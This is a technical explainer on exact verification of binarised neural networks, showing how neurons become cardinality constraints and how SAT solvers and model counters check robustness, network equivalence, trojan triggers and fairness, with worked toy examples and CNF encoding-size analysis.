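# Exact verification of binarised neural networks by logical encoding and model counting

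## What is a binarised neural network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron outputs one of two values. Engineers build BNNs mainly because they fit on small, cheap hardware. If its inputs are also binary, a BNN is a logical function, so a formula of propositional logic can describe its behaviour on every input exactly. A SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, can then determine whether any input makes the network violate a given property. A model counter can compute or estimate how many inputs do.

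Testing rarely settles either matter. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, note that a naive check of a BNN with 1,000 inputs would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ input configurations. In this field, verifying a network means proving or refuting a statement about every input in a given set, with the weights fixed at their trained values.

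### From pixels to a class label

A neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a function. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes a binarised neural network (BNN) as a chain of blocks. Each internal block applies three operations to a vector of +1s and −1s to produce another such vector.

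The linear map comes first. For each neuron it computes y = a·x + b, where x is the input vector, a is the neuron's row of +1/−1 weights and b is a real number called the bias. Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales the sum:

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the training phase, and α and γ are further parameters of the layer. All four are constants once training ends. The step activation comes last and outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

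After the final internal block, an output block applies one more linear map to compute a score for each class, then an argmax to select the class with the highest score. For images of handwritten digits, there are ten scores, one for each digit.

Narodytska and colleagues give a small example of an internal block, with two inputs and one output. The weights are +1 and −1, the bias is −0.5, and the normalisation constants are α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. Working through the four possible inputs gives this:

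| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | z | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.196 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2.5 | −0.044 | −1 |

The neuron uses real numbers internally, but its output is always +1 or −1. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, the neuron computes "x₁ or not x₂". Real-valued constants therefore don't prevent an exact logical description. Such constants are common. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) observe in *PiC-BNN* that typical BNNs keep batch normalisation and the output layer in full precision, and sometimes the input layer as well.

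The input layer needs more care because pixel values are usually not binary. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) fed 8-bit pixel values to the first layer as eight separate bits, each weighted by its power of two. Cheng and colleagues instead reduced each grey pixel to +1 or −1 before training, and gave each pixel of a traffic-sign image three Boolean variables. The choice affects what a verification result means, because flipping one bit switches a pixel between black and white in a black-and-white image, but changes its brightness by 1 to 128 levels in an 8-bit image, depending on the bit.

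### What binarisation saves and what it costs

Storing a weight in one bit instead of 32 reduces the memory it needs by a factor of 32. The arithmetic also takes less computation. The product of two values from {+1, −1} is +1 exactly when they match, so a processor can replace multiplication with the bitwise operation XNOR, which outputs 1 when two bits match, and addition with a count of the ones ("popcount"). Cheng and colleagues work through an example of a neuron with five inputs, one of them a constant for the bias. Three of the five match their weights, so the weighted sum is 2·3 − 5 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1.

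Courbariaux and colleagues packed 32 such comparisons into one register and evaluated them with three instructions on a graphics processor. Their network for MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, ran seven times faster than with their own unoptimised code, a baseline that makes the speedup look larger. On plain matrix multiplication, the binary code was 3.4 times as fast as cuBLAS, Nvidia's tuned library. Harary and colleagues report that a dedicated chip makes 560,000 classifications a second on less than a milliwatt (703 million per second per watt), with 95.2% accuracy on MNIST.

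Binarising a network makes it less accurate, though the loss can be very small on easy benchmarks. In 2016 Courbariaux and colleagues reported a test error of 0.96% on MNIST, against 0.94% for the best unbinarised network in their comparison. The gap was much wider on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *SURGE* (2026), which proposes a new training method, compares binarised versions of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. The full-precision network reaches 69.6% accuracy, and the original 2016 binarisation method reaches 42.2%. The best binarised version reaches 66.7% with two-stage training and 62.0% with a single stage. A decade of work on training has therefore reduced the loss on this task from 27 percentage points to about 3. The loss is larger for the language model BERT, which averages 72.0 on a standard suite of tasks when binarised, against 83.9 at full precision.

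Part of the difficulty is that training uses gradient descent, which adjusts weights by following the slope of the error. The step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its slope doesn't show how to adjust them. Courbariaux and colleagues got round this by keeping a real-valued copy of every weight during training and, within a limited range, passing gradients back as if the step were not there. *SURGE* corrects some of the error that this substitution introduces. Making the network bigger can also help, but *Task-Oriented Communication with Hybrid-Precision Models* (2026) points out that this increases the number of operations on the device, which reduces the saving from binarisation.

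These figures don't measure the accuracy of verified networks. The ResNet-18 versions multiply their binary values by real scale factors, and they are far larger than any network for which anyone has produced counts. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) say existing methods based on solvers and counters are limited to hundreds of neurons and a few layers, although they also say one specialised solver can handle thousands of neurons.

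Ease of verification can be a reason to accept the loss. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) verified BNNs for digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance, and compared the running time with that of verifiers for full-precision networks. They conclude that faster verification might justify the difficulty of training a BNN.

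### Satisfiability and model counting on one neuron

Propositional formulas use variables that are true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, written x or ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and" (∧). Most solvers and counters take CNF as input.

The two-input neuron above has a short description in CNF. Let v be its output:

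(¬v ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (v ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (v ∨ x₂)

The first clause prevents the output from being true when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. The other two force it to be true whenever x₁ is true or x₂ is false. Of the eight possible assignments to the three variables, four satisfy all the clauses, one for each row of the table. A formula with at least one satisfying assignment is satisfiable, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is the SAT problem. The number of satisfying assignments is the model count, here four, and computing it is the #SAT problem (read "sharp SAT"). The variable v adds no solutions because x₁ and x₂ determine its value.

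Suppose that an output of false is a fault. Adding the clause (¬v) leaves one solution, x₁ false and x₂ true, so a solver would find this input and show that the fault can occur. A model counter would count one faulty input out of four. Adding (x₁) as well makes the formula unsatisfiable, which proves that the fault never occurs when x₁ is true. Verifying a full network works the same way, but with far more clauses.

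Verification is also hard in the worst case. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether some input gives a chosen output is NP-complete. Like SAT, the problem therefore has no known algorithm that solves every instance efficiently. Their proof reverses the translation, turning a formula into a network. A neuron with three inputs and a bias of +2 outputs −1 only when all three inputs are −1, so it computes "or". A neuron with m inputs and a bias of −(m − 1) outputs +1 only when all of them are +1, so it computes "and". Together, such neurons can reproduce any CNF formula with three literals per clause, so a fast method for all BNNs would also be a fast method for SAT. Many practical instances may still be easy. Counting the inputs that give a chosen output is, in theory, harder still.

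### Two questions about one image

The property that researchers check most often is robustness: whether small changes to an input can change the network's answer. Take a trained network f, a fixed image x of n bits and a whole number k. The Hamming distance between two images is the number of bits in which they differ. The network is robust at x for the budget k if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within Hamming distance k of x. A violation is an x′ that satisfies two conditions together:

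distance(x, x′) ≤ k and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Both conditions translate into logic, and joining them to the formula for the network gives a formula whose solutions correspond to the violations.

Qualitative verification determines whether any violation exists. If the solver finds one, anyone can confirm it by running that image through the network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network is robust at x. Quantitative verification counts the violations. For an image of 784 black-and-white pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, there are 307,721 images within two pixel flips and about 2.45 trillion within five, counting the original, so listing them soon becomes impractical.

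Definitions of robustness vary, and the choice of definition can change the verification result. Narodytska and colleagues compare the network's output with the true label of x, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure even without a perturbation. They also allow other measures of change, in particular a limit on the change to any single pixel. When the network classifies x correctly, its original output and the true label are the same. The informal term "misclassified input" fits either definition.

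The set of permitted changes also affects the difficulty. Goyal and Dutta consider a rectangular patch that covers part of an image. Deciding robustness is NP-complete if every pixel in the patch can take its own value, but easy if the whole patch must have one colour. In the single-colour case, for a given patch position, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches its output at most once as the colour varies. N such neurons therefore divide the colours into at most N + 1 intervals. The network's answer is constant on each interval, so testing one colour from each is enough.

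Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, argue for counting because training is a statistical process. Designers claim that a network behaves well with high probability, so the existence of a bad input is no surprise. A network with three violations among 307,721 neighbours and a network with 100,000 both fail a yes-or-no test for whether any violation exists, and only a count separates them. Dividing the count by the number of images in the set also gives the probability of a violation, if every image is equally likely. The argument is weaker against an adversary who can search for bad inputs. The yes-or-no test remains the right one in that case, since one bad input may be all the adversary needs.

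### Exact encoding and exact count

The word "exact" has two uses in this literature, and a result can be exact in one sense without being exact in the other.

An exact encoding is a formula that agrees with the network on every input. Narodytska and colleagues claim that their translation is exact, meaning that a solution of the formula corresponds to real behaviour of the network, and that if there are no solutions, the network never behaves that way. An exact count is the true number of solutions rather than an estimate.

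Baluta and colleagues combine an exact encoding with an approximate count. Their method takes a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and returns an estimate that is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a true count of 900 would yield an estimate between 600 and 1,350 with probability at least 0.9. All the uncertainty comes from the counting, because the formula matches the network on every input. If the formula only approximated the network, an exact count would be the count for a different function.

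### From binarisation to counting

Binarisation began as a way to save memory and energy. In 2015, Courbariaux and two co-authors binarised the weights but kept the neurons at full precision. The 2016 paper extended this to the neurons' outputs, which completed the two-valued design that logical methods need.

Exact encodings followed in the autumn of 2017. Narodytska and colleagues derived theirs through integer programming and described it as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. Cheng and colleagues used methods from chip design. They turned each neuron into a circuit module, connected these modules to one for the property under test, and used standard hardware tools to convert the result into a SAT problem. Both groups asked only whether a bad input exists.

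Baluta and colleagues introduced counting in 2019. Besides measuring robustness, they counted the inputs on which a planted trigger pattern produces an attacker's chosen label, and measured how often changing a sensitive attribute such as gender alters a prediction. Yang and colleagues (2025) built a solver and an approximate counter that work on neurons directly, without expanding them into clauses, and that produce proofs that an independent program can check.

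## How does a network become a set of logical constraints?

To translate a trained network into logic, Narodytska and colleagues write each block as a mixed-integer program, remove the real-valued variables to get a pure integer program, and then replace the values +1 and −1 with true and false. Each neuron becomes a single statement that its output is true exactly when at least D of a list of literals are true. D is a whole number that depends on the neuron's trained constants.

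### A mixed-integer program for one neuron

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be any real number. It usually comes with a quantity to maximise or minimise, but the encoding doesn't need one. For a neuron with inputs x, weights a, bias b and output v, the program follows the operations of the block in order:

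y = a·x + b

σz = αy − αμ + σγ

z ≥ 0 ⇒ v = +1

z < 0 ⇒ v = −1

The second line is the batch normalisation equation with both sides multiplied by σ. The inputs and the output are +1 or −1, while y and z are real.

The last two lines are implications, which a linear program can't contain directly. The usual remedy is the "big-M" trick. Choose a constant M larger than any value that z can reach in either direction, and let q be 1 when v = +1 and 0 when v = −1. Two linear inequalities then do the work of the implications:

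z ≥ −M(1 − q) and z < Mq

When q = 1, the constraints reduce to z ≥ 0 and a bound that always holds. When q = 0, they require z < 0. Researchers had already written networks with real-valued neurons as programs of this kind, so nothing so far is specific to BNNs.

### Removing the real numbers

Once x is fixed, so are y and z, and the program can do without them. Substituting the first two lines into the condition z ≥ 0 gives

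(α/σ)(a·x + b − μ) + γ ≥ 0

Suppose that α is positive. Multiplying by σ/α and moving the constants to the right leaves

a·x ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α

The left side is a sum of +1s and −1s, so it is always an integer. An integer is at least T exactly when it is at least ⌈T⌉, which is T rounded up. Rounding the threshold therefore never changes the neuron's output. Baluta and colleagues call this step a "sound approximation", but the rounded constraint is equivalent to the original.

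For the two-input neuron of the previous section, T = −0.1 + 0.5 − 2·0.1/0.12, or about −1.27. This rounds up to −1, a single integer that replaces the neuron's five real constants. The neuron outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1, which holds for every input except x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1.

A deployed network that computes z in floating point may still disagree with the formula on a value of a·x, but only if that value lies within rounding error of T. The problem is much worse for real-valued networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that exact verifiers for such networks don't model the floating-point arithmetic of the running code, so an attacker can construct adversarial examples for networks that a verifier has declared robust.

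### From +1 and −1 to true and false

The encoding writes each input x as 2p − 1, where p is a Boolean variable equal to 1 (true) when x = +1 and 0 (false) when x = −1. For each input, it uses the literal p if the weight is +1 and ¬p if the weight is −1. This literal is true exactly when the input equals the weight.

Suppose that L of the n literals are true. Each match adds 1 to the weighted sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so a·x = L − (n − L) = 2L − n. The condition a·x ≥ T becomes

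L ≥ D, where D = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉

A condition that at least D of n literals are true is a cardinality constraint. Tying it to the output variable gives the finished description of the neuron, where l₁ to lₙ are the literals:

v ⇔ (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≥ D)

This is a reified cardinality constraint, meaning that a variable records whether the constraint holds. Both directions of the arrow are needed because, with only one, the formula would accept some assignments in which v has a value that the neuron would not produce for the given inputs.

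Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three weights of +1, a bias of −2.0, scale α = 0.8, shift γ = 2.0, mean μ = −0.37 and standard deviation σ = 1. Then

T = −0.37 + 2.0 − 2.0/0.8 = −0.87

D = ⌈(3 − 0.87)/2⌉ = ⌈1.065⌉ = 2

so the neuron outputs +1 when at least 2 of its 3 inputs are +1. Running the original arithmetic on every possible number of +1s confirms it:

| Inputs equal to +1 | Weighted sum a·x | z | Output |
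|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1.704 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.104 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.496 | +1 |
| 3 | +3 | 3.096 | +1 |

In the second row, the real-valued result is close to the point where the neuron's output flips. The integer constraint avoids such borderline cases because it compares whole numbers. Many different settings of the constants give the same neuron. For example, with the other constants fixed, any shift γ from 0.504 up to just under 2.104 produces "at least 2 of 3".

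Jia and Rinard show that a reified constraint is equivalent to two linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For the neuron above they are

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2·¬v ≥ 2

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ ≤ 1 + 2v

If v is true, the first line requires at least two true literals and the second has no effect. If v is false, the second line allows at most one true literal. This is the big-M trick again, but here the constants follow from n and D, so there is no need to estimate how large z can get.

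### When the scale is negative

Training can also make α negative, in which case a larger weighted sum gives a smaller z. Dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the condition z ≥ 0 becomes a·x ≤ T, with T given by the same expression as before. An integer is at most T exactly when it is at most ⌊T⌋, T rounded down. Substituting 2L − n for the sum gives

L ≤ ⌊(n + T)/2⌋

Saying that at most k of n literals are true is the same as saying that at least n − k of them are false. The constraint therefore returns to the "at least" form if every literal is negated:

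¬l₁ + ¬l₂ + … + ¬lₙ ≥ ⌈(n − T)/2⌉

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool that counts violations with decision diagrams, gives closed formulas for positive and negative α. It also covers α = 0, where z equals γ for every input, so the output is constant. The supplementary material to *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) derives the same rule in another notation, in which the sign of the scale determines the direction of both the inequality and the rounding.

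The three-input neuron shows the reversal when α and γ both change sign, to −0.8 and −2.0. Every z then changes sign, so every output flips. T is still −0.87, because it depends on the ratio of γ to α. The constraint is now L ≤ ⌊1.065⌋ = 1, so the neuron outputs +1 when at most one input is +1. In the negated form, at least ⌈1.935⌉ = 2 of ¬p₁, ¬p₂ and ¬p₃ must be true.

For a negative scale, Narodytska and colleagues change the rounding from up to down but do not reverse the inequality, which looks like a slip in the write-up. An encoder that followed the text literally would turn the neuron above into "at least 1 of 3", which gives the wrong output on five of the eight inputs.

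### No optimiser searches for the encoding

The derivation above involves no search, despite the term "integer program". Each threshold comes from a few arithmetic operations on known constants. According to Jia and Rinard, computing the encoding takes only "a linear scan of the network weights and architecture", and a verifier can store the result and reuse it for every image it checks. They contrast this with mixed-integer encodings of real-valued networks, which usually require estimating, for each new input, how large each hidden neuron's value can get.

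An integer-programming solver can search the integer program directly for a bad input. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) takes this approach. Narodytska and colleagues instead convert the program to cardinality constraints because they want a formula for a SAT solver. Translating the integer program directly into clauses, with every integer written in bits, would make the formula very large. Cardinality constraints allow a more compact translation, although a careless one still grows exponentially. In 2025, Yang and colleagues still described going through cardinality constraints as the way to encode a BNN in clauses.

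### A whole network with three inputs

To encode a network, join the constraints of all its neurons with "and". The output variables of one block serve as the input variables of the next:

BLK₁(x, v¹) ∧ BLK₂(v¹, v²) ∧ … ∧ OUT(vᵈ, o)

Here BLK stands for the constraints of an internal block, OUT for those of the output block, and o for the predicted class. The largest network that Baluta and colleagues encode has 100 input pixels and three internal layers with 200, 100 and 100 neurons, so it needs only 400 reified constraints before the output block, each covering 100 or 200 literals.

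Baluta and colleagues also give a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, and the neuron with the threshold of 1.065 is its first hidden neuron. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ now standing for the Boolean versions of the inputs, the constraints are

v₁ ⇔ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2)

v₂ ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1)

v₃ ⇔ (¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1)

v₄ ⇔ (x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1)

v₅ ⇔ (¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1)

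y ⇔ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 5)

"At least 1" means "or", so each of v₂ to v₅ is a clause that is false for exactly one combination of input values. Goyal and Dutta's three-input "or" neuron fits the same pattern, with T = −2 and D = ⌈1/2⌉ = 1. The output neuron needs all five of its inputs, so it is an "and".

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
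| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network computes "x₃, and at least one of x₁ and x₂", so its output is 1 on three of the eight inputs. The six constraints use nine variables in total, which gives 512 possible assignments. Exactly eight of these satisfy all the constraints, one for each row.

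The table also shows that v₂, v₃ and v₄ do not affect the output. Whenever one of them is 0, v₁ is also 0, which already determines the output. Baluta and colleagues therefore build an altered network, f₁, in which those three neurons always output 1. It computes the same function as the original network f, although most of the hidden layer has changed. In a second altered network, f₂, they delete x₂ from the first constraint, which becomes v₁ ⇔ (x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2). This changes the output only for the input 011, from 1 in f to 0 in f₂.

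The deletion that produces f₂ leaves the threshold D at 2. Setting the corresponding weight to zero in the original ±1 network, with the bias and normalisation constants unchanged, lowers D to ⌈(2 − 0.87)/2⌉ = 1 because only two inputs then contribute to the sum. The resulting network still computes f. The threshold depends on how many inputs have non-zero weights, so an encoder that supports sparse networks has to recompute it.

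### Choosing the class, and what happens in a tie

Narodytska and colleagues encode the argmax of the output block by comparing classes in pairs. Let wᵢ = aᵢ·x + bᵢ be the score of class i. For classes i and j, they introduce a Boolean variable dᵢⱼ that is true exactly when wᵢ ≥ wⱼ. The network outputs class i if dᵢⱼ is true for every j.

Each comparison is again a cardinality constraint. The condition wᵢ ≥ wⱼ rearranges to

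(aᵢ − aⱼ)·x ≥ bⱼ − bᵢ

Every entry of aᵢ − aⱼ is 0, +2 or −2. Inputs to which both classes give the same weight drop out. If m inputs remain and L of their literals are true, the left side equals 2(2L − m), so

dᵢⱼ ⇔ (L ≥ ⌈m/2 + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/4⌉)

In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, two inputs feed two classes with scores w₁ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and w₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2. Both inputs remain when w₂ is subtracted from w₁, so class 1 wins only if L, the number of inputs whose values favour it, is at least ⌈1 + 0.7/4⌉ = 2. This requires x₁ to be +1 and x₂ to be −1. Ten classes require 90 such comparisons, counting each pair in both directions.

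Narodytska and colleagues assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, and their formula depends on this assumption. If two classes tied for the top score, both would meet the condition for winning, and the formula would require o to equal both at once. No assignment can do that, so a solver would never find the tied input and a model counter would leave it out of the count. Ties are not unusual, since two classes with equal biases tie whenever exactly half of the m literals are true.

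Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing whichever of the top-scoring classes comes first in the list. To win, a later class must therefore score strictly higher than every earlier one, which raises its threshold by one whenever the expression inside the rounding is already an integer. If both biases in the two-class example were zero, the classes would tie on the two inputs where x₁ = x₂. Class 1 would then need at least one of its two literals to be true, while class 2 would need both. All four inputs would still be assigned, three to class 1 and one to class 2.

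Jia and Rinard count an attack as successful only if some wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct one, so a tie for the top score between the correct class and a wrong class is not a violation. Zhang and colleagues count such a tie as a violation if the wrong class comes first in the list. The encoding is exact only if it treats ties the same way as the deployed code.

If the scores were normalised with a separate scale for each class, the difference between two scores would have arbitrary real coefficients, and the comparison would no longer be a simple count. Jia and Rinard therefore give all classes the same scale. With this shared scale, their small network reached 55.22% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 54.74% with separate scales and 52.04% with no normalisation in the last layer.

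### Pixels with more than two values

The derivation so far works only for inputs that are +1 or −1. If each pixel is given as eight bits weighted by powers of two, as in the network of Courbariaux and colleagues, a first-layer neuron adds up terms with coefficients from 1 to 128. This produces a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a linear inequality with integer coefficients over variables that are 0 or 1, which is harder to handle than a plain count.

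Jia and Rinard keep the coefficients at 1 by encoding the pixel differently. They round its value to a multiple of a step size s. If the permitted change lets the pixel range from level 3 to level 6, for example, they write the level as 3 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃, where each t is 0 or 1. Extra clauses make the variables equal to 1 come first, so level 4 has only one code (t₁ = 1, t₂ = t₃ = 0) instead of three.

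For MNIST, Jia and Rinard train with pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rounded in steps of 0.61. This leaves only three levels, and a change of up to 0.3 in either direction can reach at most two of them, so each pixel needs at most one Boolean variable. Such coarse rounding makes the formula much easier to solve, and they say that the choice of step had no noticeable effect on test accuracy. The guarantee covers the network with the rounding built in, so the deployed system has to round its inputs in the same way.

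They also let neurons output 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, which removes the division by two from the thresholds. This also simplifies convolutional layers, which slide a small window over the image and often surround it with a border of zeros, because a zero on the border now means "false".

### Properties as formulas

For most properties, the constraints added to those of the network describe a violation, so that a solution is a counterexample. Writing BNN(x, o) for the network's constraints, a violation of robustness at an image u with correct label c and a budget of k flipped bits is a solution of

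BNN(x, o) ∧ (x differs from u in at most k bits) ∧ (o ≠ c)

The distance condition is also a cardinality constraint. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, u = 11100 and k = 2, so the condition is ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + ¬x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 2. In the three-input network, the input 111 has output 1. If at most one flip is allowed, four inputs are in range and only 110 changes the output, so the formula has one solution.

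When the budget limits the change to each pixel, Narodytska and colleagues add an integer variable τⱼ for the change to pixel j. They require that −ε ≤ τⱼ ≤ ε and that the changed pixel stay within the range of valid brightness values. They also note that this property doesn't need a full ranking of the classes. The constraints only need to express that the correct class doesn't come first, which takes nine comparisons when there are ten classes.

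Their encoding extends to a "universal" perturbation, a single change τ that makes the network misclassify many images. The formula contains one copy of the network for each image in a set S, all sharing the same τ, and a variable qᵢ that records whether copy i misclassifies its image. The last constraint requires the sum of the qᵢ to be at least ρ|S|, where ρ is the minimum fraction of images that must be misclassified. The formula grows in proportion to the number of images.

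#### Equivalence of two networks

Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Feeding the same x to both gives the formula

BNN₁(x, o₁) ∧ BNN₂(x, o₂) ∧ (o₁ ≠ o₂)

If the formula has no solution, the networks are equivalent. For f and f₁ above, it is unsatisfiable, and for f and f₂ it has the single solution 011. Narodytska and colleagues suggest using this check to find out whether compressing a network has changed its behaviour. They also propose it for preprocessing, where the two "networks" can be the same network with two transformations applied to the image in different orders, such as a rotation then a blur, or a blur then a rotation.

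#### Trojan triggers

For the planted trigger of a trojan attack, let M be the set of pixels that the trigger covers, t its pattern and ℓ the attacker's label. Baluta and colleagues write

BNN(x, o) ∧ (xⱼ = tⱼ for every j in M) ∧ (o = ℓ)

Here each solution to the formula is an input on which the attack succeeds. In a small example, the trigger is x₃ = 1 and the target output is 0. The formula already has one solution for the original network f, 001, and it has two for f₂, 001 and 011.

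The formula has one solution for f, even though nobody has tampered with f, because f gives the target output on an input that contains the trigger. The formula does not require the trigger to have caused the label, so it also covers inputs that would have received that label anyway. Comparing the tampered network with the original isolates the effect of the tampering, which here is limited to the input 011.

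#### Fairness

To test the effect of a sensitive attribute, Baluta and colleagues use two copies of the same network, one with input x and the other with input x′:

BNN(x, o) ∧ BNN(x′, o′) ∧ (sensitive attribute is s in x and s′ in x′) ∧ (all other features agree) ∧ (o = o′)

The solutions are the cases in which the change makes no difference, so a high count is good. Replacing the last condition with "o is high income and o′ is low income", or with the reverse, and counting again shows the direction of any bias. If the network has only these two outputs, each pair of inputs meets exactly one of the three conditions, so the three true counts add up to the number of pairs.

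In the three-input network, suppose that x₁ is the sensitive attribute and that it changes from 0 to 1. The output stays the same for three of the four settings of the other two inputs and rises from 0 to 1 for the fourth, where x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1.

Real data need one more constraint to exclude invalid inputs. In the census data that Baluta and colleagues use, the race attribute has five categories and takes up three bits. Three bits allow eight codes, so three of them correspond to no category. The network still produces an output for those codes, so without the constraint the count would include them.

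## Why can the formula grow exponentially, and how is that avoided?

The last step of the translation turns each neuron's cardinality constraint into clauses, and a careless method makes the formula grow exponentially. If the clauses use only the neuron's inputs and output as variables, the constraint v ⇔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ k) takes C(n+1, k) clauses, where k is the neuron's threshold (D in the previous section) and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When k is near n/2, the number of clauses roughly doubles with each extra input. Encodings avoid this growth by adding auxiliary variables that record partial counts.

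### Clauses over the neuron's own variables

Each direction of the arrow needs its own clauses. If v is true, at most n − k literals are false, so any group of n − k + 1 literals contains a true one. A clause made of ¬v and the literals of the group states this, and there are C(n, n−k+1) = C(n, k−1) such groups. If v is false, fewer than k literals are true, so any group of k contains a false one. The matching clause consists of v and the negated literals of the group, and there are C(n, k) of these. By Pascal's rule,

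C(n, k−1) + C(n, k) = C(n+1, k)

For "at least 2 of 3", the first hidden neuron of the three-input network in the previous section, this gives six clauses:

(¬v ∨ l₁ ∨ l₂) ∧ (¬v ∨ l₁ ∨ l₃) ∧ (¬v ∨ l₂ ∨ l₃)

(v ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₂) ∧ (v ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₃) ∧ (v ∨ ¬l₂ ∨ ¬l₃)

No other choice of clauses over the same variables is shorter. To see why, take the assignments that only just break the constraint: v true with exactly k − 1 true literals, or v false with exactly k. There are C(n+1, k) of these near misses, and each must make some clause false. A clause can be false under two different assignments only if it mentions no variable on which they differ. It is then also false under any mixture of the two, meaning an assignment that takes each variable's value from one or the other. But any two near misses have a mixture that the formula must accept:

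- If v is true in both, make a literal true when it is true in either. At least k literals are then true.
- If v is false in both, make a literal true only when it is true in both. Fewer than k are then true.
- If v differs, take the literals from the near miss with k − 1 true ones and v = false from the other.

So no clause can reject two near misses, and each near miss needs its own clause. Dropping any of the C(n+1, k) clauses would make the formula accept one wrong output.

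For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the count is C(101, 50), or about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses of 51 or 52 literals each. A program writing a billion clauses a second would take about six trillion years to write them all.

Extreme thresholds need far fewer clauses. "At least 1 of 100" takes 101 clauses, "at least 2" takes 5,050 and "at least 5" about 79 million. But a BNN's thresholds tend to lie near the middle, where the most clauses are needed. Since k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉, a neuron with 100 inputs has a threshold of 5 only if its trained constants make T about −90. In the networks of Cheng and colleagues, which have no batch normalisation, every threshold is exactly half the number of inputs, rounded up.

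### How much an auxiliary variable saves

The parity function, which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true, shows the effect of auxiliary variables precisely. Without them, parity on n inputs needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, a known result that Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues (2022) start from in *CNF Encodings of Parity*. Flipping any input flips the output, so every clause must mention all n variables and can reject only one assignment.

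With s auxiliary variables, an encoder can split the n inputs into s + 1 blocks and store the parity so far after each block. For 100 inputs, the number of clauses falls from about 6 × 10²⁹ with no auxiliary variables to at most 20,480 with nine and at most 400 with 99. Emdin and colleagues prove that this scheme is close to the best possible. Any encoding of parity with s auxiliary variables needs a number of clauses that grows at least in proportion to (s + 1)/n · 2^(n/(s+1)), so a few auxiliary variables are not enough when n is large. Even with no limit on auxiliary variables, parity needs at least 3n − 9 clauses, and the best construction they know uses 4n.

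Auxiliary variables also avoid exponential growth when cardinality constraints are encoded. Each variable represents a fact about part of the input, and short clauses link it to neighbouring variables.

### A running total

The simplest such encoding, the sequential counter, reads the literals one at a time and keeps a running total in unary, meaning as a row of variables in which the number of true ones is the count. Let s(i, j) be true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. There are two ways for that to happen. Either the count had already reached j, or it stood at j − 1 or more and literal i is true:

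s(i, j) ⇔ s(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ s(i−1, j−1))

Four clauses express this for each pair (i, j):

¬s(i−1, j) ∨ s(i, j)

¬lᵢ ∨ ¬s(i−1, j−1) ∨ s(i, j)

¬s(i, j) ∨ s(i−1, j) ∨ lᵢ

¬s(i, j) ∨ s(i−1, j−1)

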